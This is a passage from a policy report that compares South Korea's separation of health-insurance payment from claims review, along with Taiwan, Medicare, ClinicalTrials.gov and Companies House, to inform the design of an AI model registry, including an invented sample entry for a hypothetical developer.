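South Korea made health insurance compulsory for employees of large companies in 1977 and extended it to the whole population by 1989. More than 350 separate funds provided this insurance, and most covered a workplace or a district. The funds offered the same basic benefits, but members in poor rural areas paid a larger share of their income than members in rich cities. Administration took 9.5 per cent of spending in the funds for the self-employed and 4.8 per cent in the single fund for government and school employees. Moon (2022), in *Social health protection and health financing for universal health coverage*, describes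 how a long disagreement over merging the funds lasted until the financial crisis of 1997. The government replaced the funds with a single payer in 2000.

The old funds had shared one review office, which belonged to the association of the employees' funds, so insurers controlled the people who checked the bills. Na and Kwon (2015), in *Building Systems for Universal Health Coverage in South Korea*, report that doctors and hospitals had complained for years that the office reviewed claims with the insurers' finances in mind. They wanted reviewers to consider only whether the treatment was appropriate. The government required all providers to take part in the insurance system, so they could not avoid a harsh reviewer by refusing insured patients.

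The association and the government also supported a separate agency. The association opposed merging the funds and argued that, even if they merged, the review office should stay out of the new insurer. The government expected a specialised agency to build expertise faster and do more for the quality of care, much as Dewatripont and colleagues' model of specialisation would predict. HIRA then took over the association's reviewing work, so it began with an established system for handling claims, which a new reviewer of AI developers would lack.

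The new arrangement came under financial pressure almost at once. In 2000 the government also stopped doctors from selling the medicines they prescribed, and doctors went on strike over the lost income. To end the strikes, the government agreed to large increases in fees, which rose by 44 per cent between November 1999 and January 2001. The insurance fund had an accumulated surplus of 919 billion won in 2000 and a deficit of 1.8 trillion won in 2001. An emergency package in May 2001 froze doctors' fees, raised patients' charges and tightened the review of doctors' claims. Within a year, the government was using claims review to repair the insurer's finances, although providers had campaigned for a reviewer that would disregard them.

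### The path of a claim

Suppose a small hospital treats a woman for pneumonia and wants to be paid. It sends its claim to HIRA, not to NHIS. In 2011, when HIRA handled 1.327 billion claims worth about $46.3 billion, nearly all providers filed electronically. HIRA's software then checked each claim in five stages:

1. It looked for missing, incorrect or duplicate entries. If 30 per cent of the fields were missing or unusable, HIRA returned the claim to the provider.
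2. It compared the codes, prices and arithmetic with the official fee schedule and the price lists for medicines and supplies.
3. It compared the treatment with the rules on what the insurance covers.
4. It looked for unsafe prescriptions, such as medicines that interact badly or that pregnant women should avoid.
5. It applied more detailed rules to simple, common diseases.

HIRA returned claims only at the first stage. After that, the software flagged problems for staff reviewers, who could reduce the payment. Na and Kwon describe a further screen, in which HIRA reviews claims against a set of indicators and examines outliers more strictly. Medical questions go to committees of doctors. In 2011 these committees had 1,042 physicians, and the central committee had 41 subcommittees, one for each medical specialty. HIRA sends its decision to the hospital and to NHIS, which then pays. According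 to Na and Kwon, the whole process takes at most 15 days.

Between April and June 2011, HIRA processed 370 million claims. It returned nearly 415,000 of them as impossible to review (2.7 per cent of inpatient claims and 0.1 per cent of outpatient claims). The later stages flagged errors in 23.1 per cent of inpatient claims and 2.9 per cent of outpatient claims. Most of these flags came from the third stage, which compares claims with the coverage rules. A flag only means that a claim needs a closer look, so these rates do not show how much money providers wrongly claimed.

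A hospital that disagrees with a reduction first objects to HIRA, the agency that made the decision. It can then take the case to the Health Insurance Dispute Mediation Committee, which is attached to the health ministry, and finally to court.

Because HIRA receives the claims, NHIS cannot withhold a file, choose which ones HIRA sees or attach a comment about the state of the fund. But HIRA also has to collect the documents, which was the registrar's clerical work in Dunmore's case. South Korea's experience of separating payment from review supports keeping a reviewer away from the payer's budget. It gives much less support to a rule that a reviewer should never collect its own filings, since HIRA has done so on a very large scale.

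### A reviewer that also writes the rules

HIRA is much smaller than NHIS. Kwon, in *Price setting and price regulation in health care*, puts HIRA's staff at about 2,500 and NHIS's at about 14,000. NHIS has 178 branch offices and also runs the country's long-term care insurance, while HIRA needs mainly specialists. In 2012, 63 per cent of HIRA's 1,711 employees were doctors, pharmacists, nurses or other health specialists.

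Besides reviewing claims, these specialists classify medical procedures for the fee schedule, help work out what procedures cost, and judge whether new medicines are worth covering. Since 2010 HIRA has also run a system that warns doctors and pharmacists of dangerous drug combinations before the patient receives them. Someone designing a review body for AI might want to combine duties in the same way, because people who examine hundreds of cases learn where the rules are unclear. But the agency can then settle an unclear rule while applying it to a provider.

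In October 2026, a dispute over X-ray billing reached the National Assembly. Orthopaedic clinics often take three X-rays of the spine or legs and join them into one long picture. Clinics had been billing for three, and no official guideline covered whether they should bill for one. According to Shin (2026), in *Lawmakers press for NHIS police powers and rebuke HIRA*, the legislator Seo Mi-hwa told the assembly that HIRA's inspectors had informed clinics that it had decided internally to allow only one charge, and had invited those who disagreed to sue. HIRA's head, Hong Seung-kwon, apologised. Seo's account includes neither NHIS's finances nor pressure from a minister. An independent reviewer can treat people unfairly for reasons of its own. Requiring HIRA to publish its criteria before applying them would have helped the clinics more than making it more independent.

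HIRA also ties some of hospitals' income to their results. Its first scheme graded 43 large hospitals on their treatment of heart attacks and their use of caesarean sections. The best group received a bonus worth 1 per cent of its insurance payments, and hospitals that later fell below a fixed score lost 1 per cent. Kwon reports modest gains, including a 1.55 per cent improvement in the heart-attack measure in a year. But the scheme has focused on areas where performance is easy to measure rather than those with the most serious problems, and mostly on big hospitals for the same reason. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this bias in any agency where only some of the work is measurable, and moving the reviewers out of the insurer did not remove it.

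### Complaints about the division

Na and Kwon see potential for checks and balances in the two-agency system, and credit HIRA with bringing a new management culture into health insurance. They also see a risk that the agencies duplicate each other's work or work against each other. NHIS often complains that the HIRA committee in charge of the benefit package neglects cost and consumers' preferences. This matters to NHIS in the case of medicines, because it negotiates the price with the manufacturer only after HIRA has decided that a medicine deserves coverage. By then, the manufacturer knows that the experts want the product.

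NHIS's complaint is partly evidence that the separation works, since HIRA's founders wanted reviewers to put medical judgement ahead of the insurer's budget. But HIRA's decisions about coverage commit far more money than a decision about one claim, and somebody has to compare their cost with other uses of the premiums. A committee of 25, chaired by the vice minister of health, has the final say on benefits, fees and premium rates. Eight members represent people who pay premiums and eight represent providers. The other eight are four independent experts and one representative each from the health ministry, the finance ministry, NHIS and HIRA. Payers and providers nearly always vote against each other, so the experts often decide the result. The government nominates those experts, and providers accuse them of bias.

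The health ministry oversees both agencies. It approves their budgets, influences the choice of their senior officers and makes the policy they carry out. HIRA gets most of its income from a charge on NHIS, so it does not depend on payments from the hospitals it reviews. The central pools proposed for auditors have the same aim. But the ministry still controls the size of HIRA's budget. On money and appointment, two of the four parts of independence, HIRA is fairly well protected from NHIS but poorly protected from the government. This weakness, which Carrigan's account of offshore drilling would suggest looking for, may explain how an independent reviewer became part of the 2001 rescue package.

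Problems with data are harder to attribute to the separation. HIRA holds detailed records of claims and prescriptions, while NHIS holds information on members' incomes and tracks their use of health care over their lives. Finding out whether poorer patients receive worse treatment requires both kinds of record. The OECD's *Towards an Integrated Health Information System in Korea* ranks the country's health datasets among the best in the OECD but lists obstacles to sharing them, including a lack of trust, weak incentives and restrictive laws. These obstacles affect hospitals, researchers and several public agencies, and many would remain if NHIS and HIRA merged. Na and Kwon consider the shared information system one of the main reasons the two agencies communicate effectively.

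HIRA has also had conflicts of interest among its experts. In April 2021 its cancer committee considered whether insurance should cover a lung cancer medicine as a first treatment. One member was a professor who led the clinical trial of a competing medicine. Lee (2021), in *Impartiality of reimbursement review system undermined*, reports that a legislator, Suh Jung-sook, accused HIRA of breaking its own rule, which excludes members whose personal or economic interests prevent them from being objective. HIRA's president at the time, Kim Sun-min, partly agreed but said it would be difficult to exclude everyone who had taken part in a competitor's trial. The doctors who know most about new lung cancer medicines are often the ones running trials of them. Such conflicts would be harder to avoid in frontier AI evaluation, a much smaller field than the national medical profession HIRA could draw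 on.

### The payer's attempt to gain police powers

NHIS, which lost the review of claims in 2000, has recently tried to have some of its staff made special judicial police, officials outside the ordinary police who can investigate crimes in their own field. They would investigate illegally established providers, chiefly "administrator-run hospitals", which are run under a doctor's name by someone with no right to open a hospital, and pharmacies that operate on a borrowed licence. These providers are not entitled to insurance money, however good their treatment.

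At present, NHIS can inspect a suspect hospital but must refer a criminal case to the police. It says that police investigations take 11 months on average, which gives owners time to hide their money, and that its own investigators would need three months. Asia Today's *NHIS police plan gathers speed* reports that under this system, NHIS demanded the return of 2.9 trillion won (roughly $2 billion) from illegal providers between 2009 and 2025 and recovered 8.79 per cent of it.

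In February 2025 a National Assembly subcommittee put off a decision because members feared abuse of the police powers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Failure to Pass the 'Health Insurance Special Judicial Police Act'*. In December President Lee Jae-myung told NHIS to appoint as many investigators as it needed. Kim and Yoo's *Administrator-run hospitals thrive while police plan stalls* puts the intended number at 40 to 50 and reports that the Justice Ministry objected because it saw nothing in these cases that required special expertise. The assembly's advisers pointed out that NHIS's staff are not civil servants. South Korea has given police powers to people outside government only in unusual situations, such as to ship captains at sea.

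NHIS prepared to launch an investigation unit even though the law had not changed. By July it had a team of 37 working on the plan and approval for 31 extra posts (Park, *NHIS prepares to launch investigation unit*). The bill finally passed the subcommittee on 11 November 2026. Edaily's *NHIS police bill passes judiciary subcommittee* (2026) reports that even members of the ruling party worried about abuse, and that NHIS had to propose safeguards before the full committee considered the bill. On 17 November NHIS still had no power to investigate crimes directly (Pressian, *NHIS union calls for special police*).

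Providers objected on the same grounds as before 2000. Seoul Shinmun's *An insurer as an investigator too?* (2026) reported that the Korean Hospital Association argued that criminal investigation goes beyond an insurer's role, and that the health ministry and local governments already have investigators whose skills the state could improve. Doctors in Daegu compared the plan to making one person both player and referee. Because NHIS pays providers, inspects them and sues them to recover money, the doctors feared that it would use criminal investigations to improve its recovery figures, according to Pressian's *Daegu doctors oppose NHIS police bill*. They proposed that NHIS instead pass its evidence quickly to a specialised police team.

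The union replies that the investigators would deal only with illegal ownership and never with ordinary billing. That limit removes much of the conflict, because whether a doctor really owns a hospital is a question of fact that does not depend on the insurer's view of good treatment. NHIS would still have a financial conflict, since proving illegal ownership allows it to demand back everything it has paid. Choi Byung-il, a lawyer quoted in Asia Today, raised a different problem. If the same official carries out an administrative inspection and then a criminal investigation, statements a doctor made while cooperating with the first can be used as evidence in the second. NHIS could reduce this risk by keeping its inspectors and investigators apart.

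The union also reports that in 2025 NHIS found about 107 billion won in false or improper claims at 23,483 institutions. Some had billed cosmetic skin treatments as insured ones, and others had invented visits or altered the hours that patients spent in hospital. HIRA's reviewers work from documents, so they can see that a treatment does not match a diagnosis, but an invented visit with a plausible diagnosis looks real to them, and someone has to go to the clinic to detect it. The health ministry also investigates on site, and Lee (2026), in *Gov't launches first national health insurance fraud probe in 2 years*, reported that it planned a new round of these investigations for the second half of the year.

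By 2026, HIRA, NHIS and the ministry were all checking providers in some form, and both agencies had lent staff to a task force that prosecutors set up in May. Asia Business Daily's *Over-Treatment Is the Main Culprit Behind NHIS Financial Crisis* reported in February that NHIS had also announced its own analysis of excessive treatment, although assessing whether treatment is appropriate is HIRA's job. An agency that bears the cost of bad claims will look for ways to find them, even if the statute assigns review to another body. An AI registrar would have less reason to do this because it loses no money when a filing is false. But it might be blamed for keeping a false filing on its register, and it could start doing its own checks for that reason.

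### Taiwan and US Medicare

Taiwan has a single payer but no separate reviewer. Its National Health Insurance Administration (NHIA), an agency of the health ministry, collects premiums, pays providers and reviews their claims, using outside doctors to judge medical questions. NHIA's *National Health Insurance Annual Report 2025-2026* reports 2,980 employees at the end of 2024, for nearly 24 million insured people and 31,316 contracted institutions. HIRA alone has almost as many staff. This difference isn't good evidence that separating review from payment requires more staff, because NHIS, which reviews no claims before payment, has nearly five times as many staff as NHIA for about twice the population.

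Taiwan's payment system also weakens the payer's motive to refuse claims. Taiwan sets yearly budgets for hospitals, dentists and other groups of providers, and pays most claims in points. If providers claim more points than expected, each point is worth less. When NHIA rejects a claim, most of the money goes to other providers in the same group rather than back to NHIA. South Korea mostly pays a set fee for each service with no overall limit, so every rejected claim saves NHIS money. A government can therefore deal with this conflict of interest by changing the payment rules or by separating the reviewer from the payer, and changing the rules may be easier.

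Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, uses independent reviewers at a later stage, the second appeal. In its traditional form, private companies under contract to the government process claims, pay them and hear the first appeal. A provider or patient who loses can then go to a qualified independent contractor, another company that took no part in the earlier decisions. If the dispute is about whether a treatment was medically necessary, doctors or other health professionals examine it. Further appeals go to an administrative law judge, an appeals council and then a federal court. The same federal agency hires both groups of companies, so the second-appeal reviewers are not independent of the government.

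| System | Who pays | Who reviews first | First appeal | Second appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | NHIS | HIRA | HIRA | Dispute committee attached to the health ministry |
| Taiwan | NHIA | NHIA, with outside doctors | NHIA | Dispute committee attached to the health ministry |
| Traditional US Medicare | Private companies under federal contract | The same companies | The same company that made the decision | A qualified independent contractor |

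An AI agency short of experts might find Medicare's arrangement attractive because it would need independent reviewers only for disputed cases. These reviewers would protect developers from an overly strict agency, since a developer like Dunmore would appeal if its safety case were wrongly rejected. They would not see wrongful approvals, which are more dangerous, unless they also examined a sample of the cases that nobody had appealed. Nobody appeals when Medicare pays a hospital's false bill, and Dunmore would likewise have no reason to complain if the agency wrongly accepted its safety case. The public would probably not know that anything was wrong.

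### Judging the results

None of the published figures from South Korea isolates the effect of separating the payer from the reviewer, because too much else changed at about the same time. In 2000 the government merged the funds, created HIRA and stopped doctors from selling medicines. Within the next 18 months it raised fees and then tightened review. The share of claims that included an antibiotic prescription fell by 26 percentage points between 2000 and 2007, but Na and Kwon attribute the fall to the new rules on selling medicines. Life expectancy also rose over that period, for many reasons unrelated to insurance.

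Speed and transparency are better candidates, but they may not depend on having a separate agency. Na and Kwon say that explicit criteria make it clear to providers what HIRA has refused to pay for and why, and that information technology keeps administrative costs low. But central review began under the association of funds, and NHIS could have run the same five checks with the same software. HIRA's independence might add greater trust in the result, which neither the processing time nor the error rate measures.

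The spread of private charges makes it harder to judge costs. HIRA controls only what the public insurance covers. Kwon explains that a doctor can provide covered and uncovered services in the same visit and set high prices for the uncovered ones to make up for low official fees. A stricter reviewer could therefore save the fund money while patients pay more. Developers could respond to AI review in a similar way if the law covered public releases but not models a company uses internally.

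South Korea's long-term care insurance, introduced in 2008, may offer a useful comparison. NHIS collects the contributions, decides which applicants qualify for care and pays the providers, without the separate reviewer that health insurance has had since 2000. Researchers could compare how often applicants and providers challenge decisions in the two schemes, and how often they win. The comparison would be imperfect, because it is easier to write rules for help with washing and dressing than for hospital treatment. But unlike a comparison with Taiwan, it would keep the country, ministry and payer the same.

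### Standard claims and novel ones

In 2011 HIRA received an average of 42 claims a second, while the worked comparison of one and two bodies for AI assumed 40 filings a year. If every HIRA employee had spent 2,000 hours only reviewing claims, they would have had about nine seconds for each one. The average claim was worth about $35. When claims are that small, a reviewer has to let software handle nearly all of them and accept some errors, each of which does little harm.

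HIRA also reviews enough providers, more than 80,000, to learn what is normal. It can compare a clinic's prescriptions with those of thousands of similar clinics and examine the ones that stand out. A reviewer of five frontier developers has too few to compare in this way. If Dunmore's safety case were unlike the other four, Dunmore might have been careless, or it might have noticed a risk the others had missed.

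HIRA's reviewers can also look up most answers. In 2014 the official lists priced 7,489 procedures, 18,262 materials and 15,734 medicines, though clinics and inspectors still disagreed about an X-ray. The reviewer of Osprey 2 would have no list this detailed, and would have to explain each judgement at length to someone who could reasonably disagree. The five-stage software is therefore a poor model for testing an AI system, but its first stage, which returns incomplete forms, would suit an AI registry well.

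Korean providers feared a reviewer that refused too much, but an AI agency is more likely to accept too much. HIRA's appeals process lets providers challenge harsh decisions. An AI reviewer would also need a way for someone outside both the agency and the company to challenge lenient ones.

Finally, HIRA's findings take effect almost automatically. A hospital has already spent money treating the patient and receives nothing until HIRA has finished, so it has a strong incentive to file promptly and answer questions. Dunmore is not waiting for a payment from the state. Unless a law prevents it from releasing Osprey 2 before the review ends, it can sell access to the model while the reviewer is still asking for documents, and an unfavourable finding will have no effect on the company until another office decides to act.

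## Building the registry and checking its entries

South Korea's HIRA can return an incomplete claim because official rules specify what a claim must contain. An AI registrar needs equally definite rules, starting with what each entry describes, which could be a developer, a model, one deployment of a model or an individual autonomous agent.

### What to register

Illinois and New York chose to register developers. A list of developers gives a regulator each responsible company's name and an address for legal papers, and the few companies it covers can register quickly. But it doesn't include what each company has built.

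*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes registering models instead. Hadfield, a co-author, first put forward this idea with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in July 2023, and she develops it in her 2026 proposal. Under the 2024 plan, a developer registers each qualifying model with the national government before giving the public access to it.

Models are harder to count than companies because one name can cover many models. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, the name covered eight models of very different sizes, and by 2024 it could cover at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer group similar models into a family and give full details only for the most capable member on each measure, such as size or training data. They would require all members to have the same security measures and to meet any rule that applies to the most capable one,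 to discourage developers from putting all their models into one family to save paperwork.

An entry for a model still does not show differences in how people use it. Osprey 2 could answer questions from the public under heavy filtering while hundreds of copies write code in Dunmore's laboratory with few restrictions. Registering each deployment would record both uses, but thousands of businesses might build products on one model, and registering all those products would overwhelm a small office. A registry could require entries only for deployments that the developer runs itself.

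Hadfield would create a second registry so that people know whom to sue over the actions of autonomous agents, which take general instructions, make a plan and carry it out with tools such as email or computer code. Hadfield compares agents to corporations, which must name someone to accept legal papers. If legislators make users or developers liable for what agents do, each agent needs a public link to a responsible person or business. If they let agents own property and make contracts in their own name, as corporations do, the registry would also have to link each agent to its assets. Private identification schemes could not do this alone, because they bind only their members.

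This registry would suit an agent that spends months buying goods from strangers, but it would be a poor fit for a laboratory that starts hundreds of agents for an afternoon's test. For the test, a deployment entry could record how many agents run at once and what they may do, and the developer could keep a log of each one.

| Unit | What an entry captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who is responsible and who owes filings | The number, power and uses of its models |
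| Model | Size, training, test results and security | Differences between uses, and unreleased models if the duty begins at release |
| Deployment | Users, tools and safeguards in one setting, including inside the company | Customers' products, unless customers also register |
| Agent | Who answers for a particular agent's actions | The risks of the underlying model, and agents that exist only briefly |

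The 2024 plan does not cover models that a developer uses only internally. McKernon and colleagues accept that such a model could cause harm, for example if its developer lost control of it during testing or if someone stole its weights. They note that American companies must register drugs before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture. They chose public release as the starting point because developers know less about a model earlier on and many experimental models never reach the public. Over time, they would like governments to have information about models during development.

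The Hugging Face incident, which began inside OpenAI, weakens the case for waiting. A registry limited to public releases might have had no entry for the models involved. Linked entries for developers, models and deployments, including internal ones, would close this gap without requiring a separate entry for every agent.

### The entry threshold

McKernon and colleagues suggest thresholds that would have excluded every model deployed before January 2024 but captured the next generation. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

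- training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations
- the training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text
- the model uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time when it runs
- training used at least 10²³ operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a high-risk field or has been shown to make dangerous work in one easier

The high-risk fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks, and AI that can copy or improve itself. The condition for these fields would cover a small model trained on genetic sequences, which California's single threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss. All these thresholds are substitutes for measuring danger directly, which McKernon and colleagues thought tests could not yet do reliably.

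Hadfield would instead place the threshold where the government's knowledge of AI ends, whether or not danger begins there. The two approaches could move the threshold in opposite directions. Under Hadfield's, officials could raise it to the next generation of models as they learn about the current one. But a threshold meant to track risk may have to fall, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power. A legislature could let an agency change the threshold by regulation and require it to state which aim it is pursuing.

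### Identifiers and a sample entry

Companies merge and rename their products, so names make poor identifiers. A registrar can instead give each developer, model and deployment a permanent number that contains no information about its owner and is never reused. Each new version of a model also needs its own number. Hadfield points out that outsiders who test a private model over the internet can't easily tell whether the company has since changed it, or which model answered a particular question. Developers could file a digital fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code calculated from the weights file. Changing any number in the file changes the code. A reviewer with access to the weights could then confirm that they belong to the registered version.

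McKernon and colleagues propose that each entry give the developer's legal identity and contacts, the model's size and general design, the computing power and data used in training, and whether others can download the model. Developers would also describe the model's purpose in plain language, their security measures, any tests they had run and how they monitor the model after release. They would name any cloud provider and give the total capacity of their computing clusters, but would not be asked where the data centres are, because a leak could help saboteurs.

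The entry below adapts these fields to an internal deployment of Osprey 2. It describes the deployment as of 1 July, after the extra training in June and before the August incident. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment number | P-2093 | Public |
| Developer | Dunmore, D-0412 | Public |
| Model and version | Osprey 2, M-1187, June version | Public |
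| Status | Active since 2 April, internal use only | Public |
| Purpose | Writing and testing research code | Public |
| Responsible person | Head of research systems, with an emergency telephone number | Government |
| Agents | Up to 500 at once. They may run code but may not use the internet | Government |
| Training before registration | 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations | Government |
| Training since registration | 0.4 × 10²⁶ operations, completed 20 June | Government |
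| Hardware | 80,000 chips rented from a named cloud provider | Government |
| Fingerprint of the weights | Filed 22 June | Government |
| Safety case | Filed in March. Dunmore must replace it if further training exceeds 10 per cent of the original | Date public, contents government |
| Monitoring | Automatic alerts for unusual network traffic, sent to the engineer on duty | Government |
| Linked incident reports | None | Government |
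| Last confirmed | 1 July, by the head of compliance | Public |

A clerk could find the problem in this entry with a calculator. The June training added 16 per cent to the original training, more than the 10 per cent Dunmore allowed itself, yet the safety case still dates from March. The registrar could have asked for the missing safety case before the August incident. In the original story, an investigator had to find the June training in Dunmore's logs.

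### Updates and retention

The update rules in McKernon and colleagues' 2024 plan would have missed this breach. They require a full new submission when a version exceeds the most capable earlier one by 20 per cent in size, computing power, training data or the results of a dangerous-capability test. A model deployed more than two years after its family's first registration would have to be registered under a new family. Smaller changes require only the name of the new version. Osprey 2's June version, at 16 per cent, would have counted as a smaller change.

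A registry could solve this by requiring an update when a model reaches one of its developer's own limits, in addition to the general 20 per cent rule. Some changes, such as giving agents internet access, weakening security or letting outsiders download the weights, matter even if the model stays the same. A short deadline for reporting these changes would be more useful than a routine check months later.

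Routine checks still catch changes that nobody reported. McKernon and colleagues want developers to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. They thought quarterly updates, which the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, would put constant pressure on developers and add little information about safety. They feared annual updates would leave entries out of date. Since then, California and New York have introduced quarterly risk filings, so a quarterly confirmation in those states would add only a few minutes to work developers already have to do.

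The registrar also needs to keep earlier versions of each entry. Otherwise, if Dunmore overwrote its entry in June, an investigator could not see what it had claimed in March. California will require registered auditors to keep their reports for at least ten years, and a registry could adopt the same minimum, counting from the day the developer retires a deployment. If the developer has let outsiders download the model, the entry should probably remain permanently, because nobody can recall all the copies.

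### Public and confidential fields

McKernon and colleagues would keep almost everything confidential at first. The public could search for a model and learn only whether its developer had registered it. Competitors could benefit from details of a model's design, and criminals could learn from test results which dangerous tasks it performs well. Hadfield's registry of models would also be confidential, and she would leave public transparency to other laws. Her registry of agents would have to be more open, since people who deal with an agent need to find out who is responsible for it.

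Confidential records can still be stolen. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employees' files. They also count the lack of public scrutiny as an advantage, because it would make the registry easier to set up. But it would also make it easier for a registrar to tolerate missing filings. To guard against this, the sample entry makes the dates of filings and confirmations public but keeps their contents private. Outsiders could then see that Dunmore had trained a new version in June and had not filed a safety case since March.

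### Who runs the registry and stores incident reports

McKernon and colleagues want a national government agency to run the registry with very little outsourcing. They accept that private firms can be faster and cheaper, but they point to the credit-rating agencies before 2008 and to Boeing, which investigators criticised for its part in certifying its own aircraft. They also want officials to gain technical knowledge by handling the entries and to pass it on to the people who write AI policy.

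The registry McKernon and colleagues propose has no licensing rules or compulsory safety standards, and it might not hold incident reports. Developers would use it to explain when they would alert the authorities to an incident, while the reports themselves could go into a separate database. The researchers suggest linking the two so that officials can match incidents to models, which would require every report to include the deployment number. Storing the reports separately is useful because they may contain unproven accusations or whistleblowers' names, which a clerk who updates addresses doesn't need to see.

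### Checks that don't judge safety

A registrar can do a good deal to detect false entries without deciding whether a model is safe. Besides checking that an entry is complete, staff can confirm that the company exists and that the person who signed the entry works there and had authority to sign.

Comparing an entry with outside records can reveal more. For example, a registrar could estimate the amount of training from a cloud provider's invoices. If each of Dunmore's 80,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, the chips will perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days and about 0.4 × 10²⁶ more in another two weeks. If the invoices showed those two extra weeks but Dunmore's entry listed no further training, the registrar would have reason to ask what the chips had been used for.

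The invoices would not prove that Dunmore had lied, because it might have used the chips to serve customers or to train a different model. The estimate is also rough. The total would be a quarter lower if the chips had run at 30 per cent of full speed, and a quarter higher at 50 per cent. The method is therefore better for finding a training run that a developer left out than for correcting a slightly low figure. A legislature would also have to give the registrar the right to see the invoices. A developer that owns its data centres has no such invoices, though its electricity bills might provide a cruder check.

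Some checks are simpler. If an entry names an outside laboratory that tested the model, the registrar can ask the laboratory to confirm this. The registrar can also compare the entry with the developer's published safety framework and with its filings in other jurisdictions.

### Checking a random sample

Comparing every statement in every entry with the original logs, contracts and test results would take too long, so a registrar could do this for a random sample. Suppose the register has 40 entries, of which 4 are false, and staff fully check 10. The chance that all 10 are true is

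36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × … × 27/31 ≈ 0.30

The sample therefore finds at least one false entry about 70 per cent of the time. On average it finds one of the four.

| Entries fully checked | Chance of finding at least one of 4 false entries | Chance of finding the only false entry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 70% | 25% |
| 15 | 86% | 37.5% |
| 20 | 95% | 50% |

These figures assume that a full check always exposes a false entry. At the 60 per cent detection rate used in the earlier comparison of one and two bodies, checking 10 entries would expose at least one of the four false entries about 49 per cent of the time. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the register is accurate. Repeated sampling makes detection more likely. If the same four false entries stayed on the register for a year and the registrar drew a new sample of 10 each quarter, perfect checks would find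 at least one of them about 99 per cent of the time.

Sampling could also deter false filings, but only if the penalty is large enough. If 10 of 40 entries are checked at random, a developer that files one false entry has a 25 per cent chance of having it checked. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the expected fine is at most $250,000. That is about a quarter of what one leading AI engineer costs per year, on Thomas's estimate. A large developer might care more about the publicity than the fine.

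The registrar should choose the sample after the entries arrive, so that developers can't predict which ones it will check. It should also check the most worrying entries separately, because a purely random sample might leave out the most dangerous deployment. Checking only suspicious entries would exaggerate the proportion of false ones. Some entries will raise questions that only a specialist can answer, and the registrar would pass those to a reviewer.

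### ClinicalTrials.gov

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of medical trials, shows how a registry can fail to receive required filings when enforcement is weak. The National Library of Medicine, part of the National Institutes of Health, runs the register. A 2007 law requires the organisations responsible for many trials of drugs and medical devices to register them and, in most cases, to report results within a year of collecting the main data. Another agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), handles most enforcement and can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day for missing results.

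DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre measured compliance in a 2020 study in *The Lancet*. Of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 64 per cent had reported them, and 41 per cent had done so on time. The FDA had not fined anyone by then. It issued its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

Researchers may have reported results late because they could ignore the deadline without losing anything they needed. They had a stronger reason to register trials, because leading medical journals had refused since 2005 to publish trials that were not registered in advance. This difference may explain the late reports better than the split between the two agencies does. The FDA also has to approve medicines and inspect factories, and a single agency with all these duties might have given late reports just as little attention.

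The study was possible because ClinicalTrials.gov publishes trial dates and the results it receives, so outsiders could work out which reports were late without help from either agency. Under the 2024 plan for an AI registry, outsiders would see only whether a model was registered, so they could not do the same.

### Companies House

For most of its history, Companies House, the UK's company register, accepted properly completed forms without checking whether their contents were true. Companies House's *Then and now* (2025) describes the wider powers it has had since March 2024. The register can now query or reject a filing that appears incomplete, inaccurate or misleading, and it can remove false entries without always waiting for a complaint.

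Companies House stopped 26,797 suspicious filings in the year to March 2026, up from 10,588 the year before, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). About a third of the stopped filings were applications to create new companies. It accepted 16.5 million filings in the same year, or about 616 for each one it stopped. The increase in stopped filings could reflect better detection, more fraudulent filings, or both. These figures don't measure how many false filings got through, but fully checking a random sample of accepted filings would give an estimate.

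Cleaning up old entries has been a much larger job. By March 2026 the agency had removed 22,900 inaccurate or misleading documents, 119,000 addresses of company officers and the registered addresses of 151,000 companies. The annual report lists these removals under the year's work, but the government's announcement, *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*, gives them as totals since March 2024. They give some idea of how many bad entries build up when filings go unchecked for so long. An AI registry that starts with a few dozen entries can avoid most of this work by checking them from the first day.

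Since 18 November 2025, company directors and the people who own or control companies have had to prove their identity. Those already on the register had a one-year transition period. A year later, 88.1 per cent of companies had met the requirements, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026), and another 11.4 per cent were in the process that leads to compliance or enforcement. The checks have also led to more than 75,000 corrections to personal data.

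Proof of identity does not show who controls a company. In March 2026 Companies House discovered that people in a Northern Irish community had accepted money to share their personal details, which others used to set up fraudulent companies. Those people were real, so checking that they existed would not have exposed the fraud. The agency responded by adding checks to every application from the area. Likewise, an AI registrar that verifies who signs Dunmore's entry will learn who is responsible for it but not whether it is true.

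Companies House also relies on outsiders for some identity checks. Accountants and other authorised firms had verified 783,000 people by March 2026, about a fifth of the total. Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026) lists complicit firms among the common forms of abuse and reports that the agency had by then suspended 74 firms and ended the authorisation of 56. This gives some support to McKernon and colleagues' preference for direct government operation, because a registrar that delegates its checks has to check the firms that carry them out. People who file documents for companies do not yet have to verify their identity, and Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan* reports that this requirement will begin no earlier than November 2027.

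Five companies with shared addresses and directors filed false accounts with Companies House, claiming sales of up to £642 million although they had no genuine business. They named reputable accountants and solicitors as their auditors without those firms' knowledge. Companies House referred the companies to the Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct, and the High Court closed them down. Checking the entries with the supposed auditors by telephone would have exposed the lie without anyone having to judge the accounts.

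Referrals like these are still rare. Companies House sent 231 cases to the Insolvency Service in the year to March 2026, and the progress report records 19 new investigations as a result. Over the same period, it used its own powers to deal with problems at about 158,000 companies. Companies House can correct an address or reject a form on its own, but it usually needs another body to investigate fraud.

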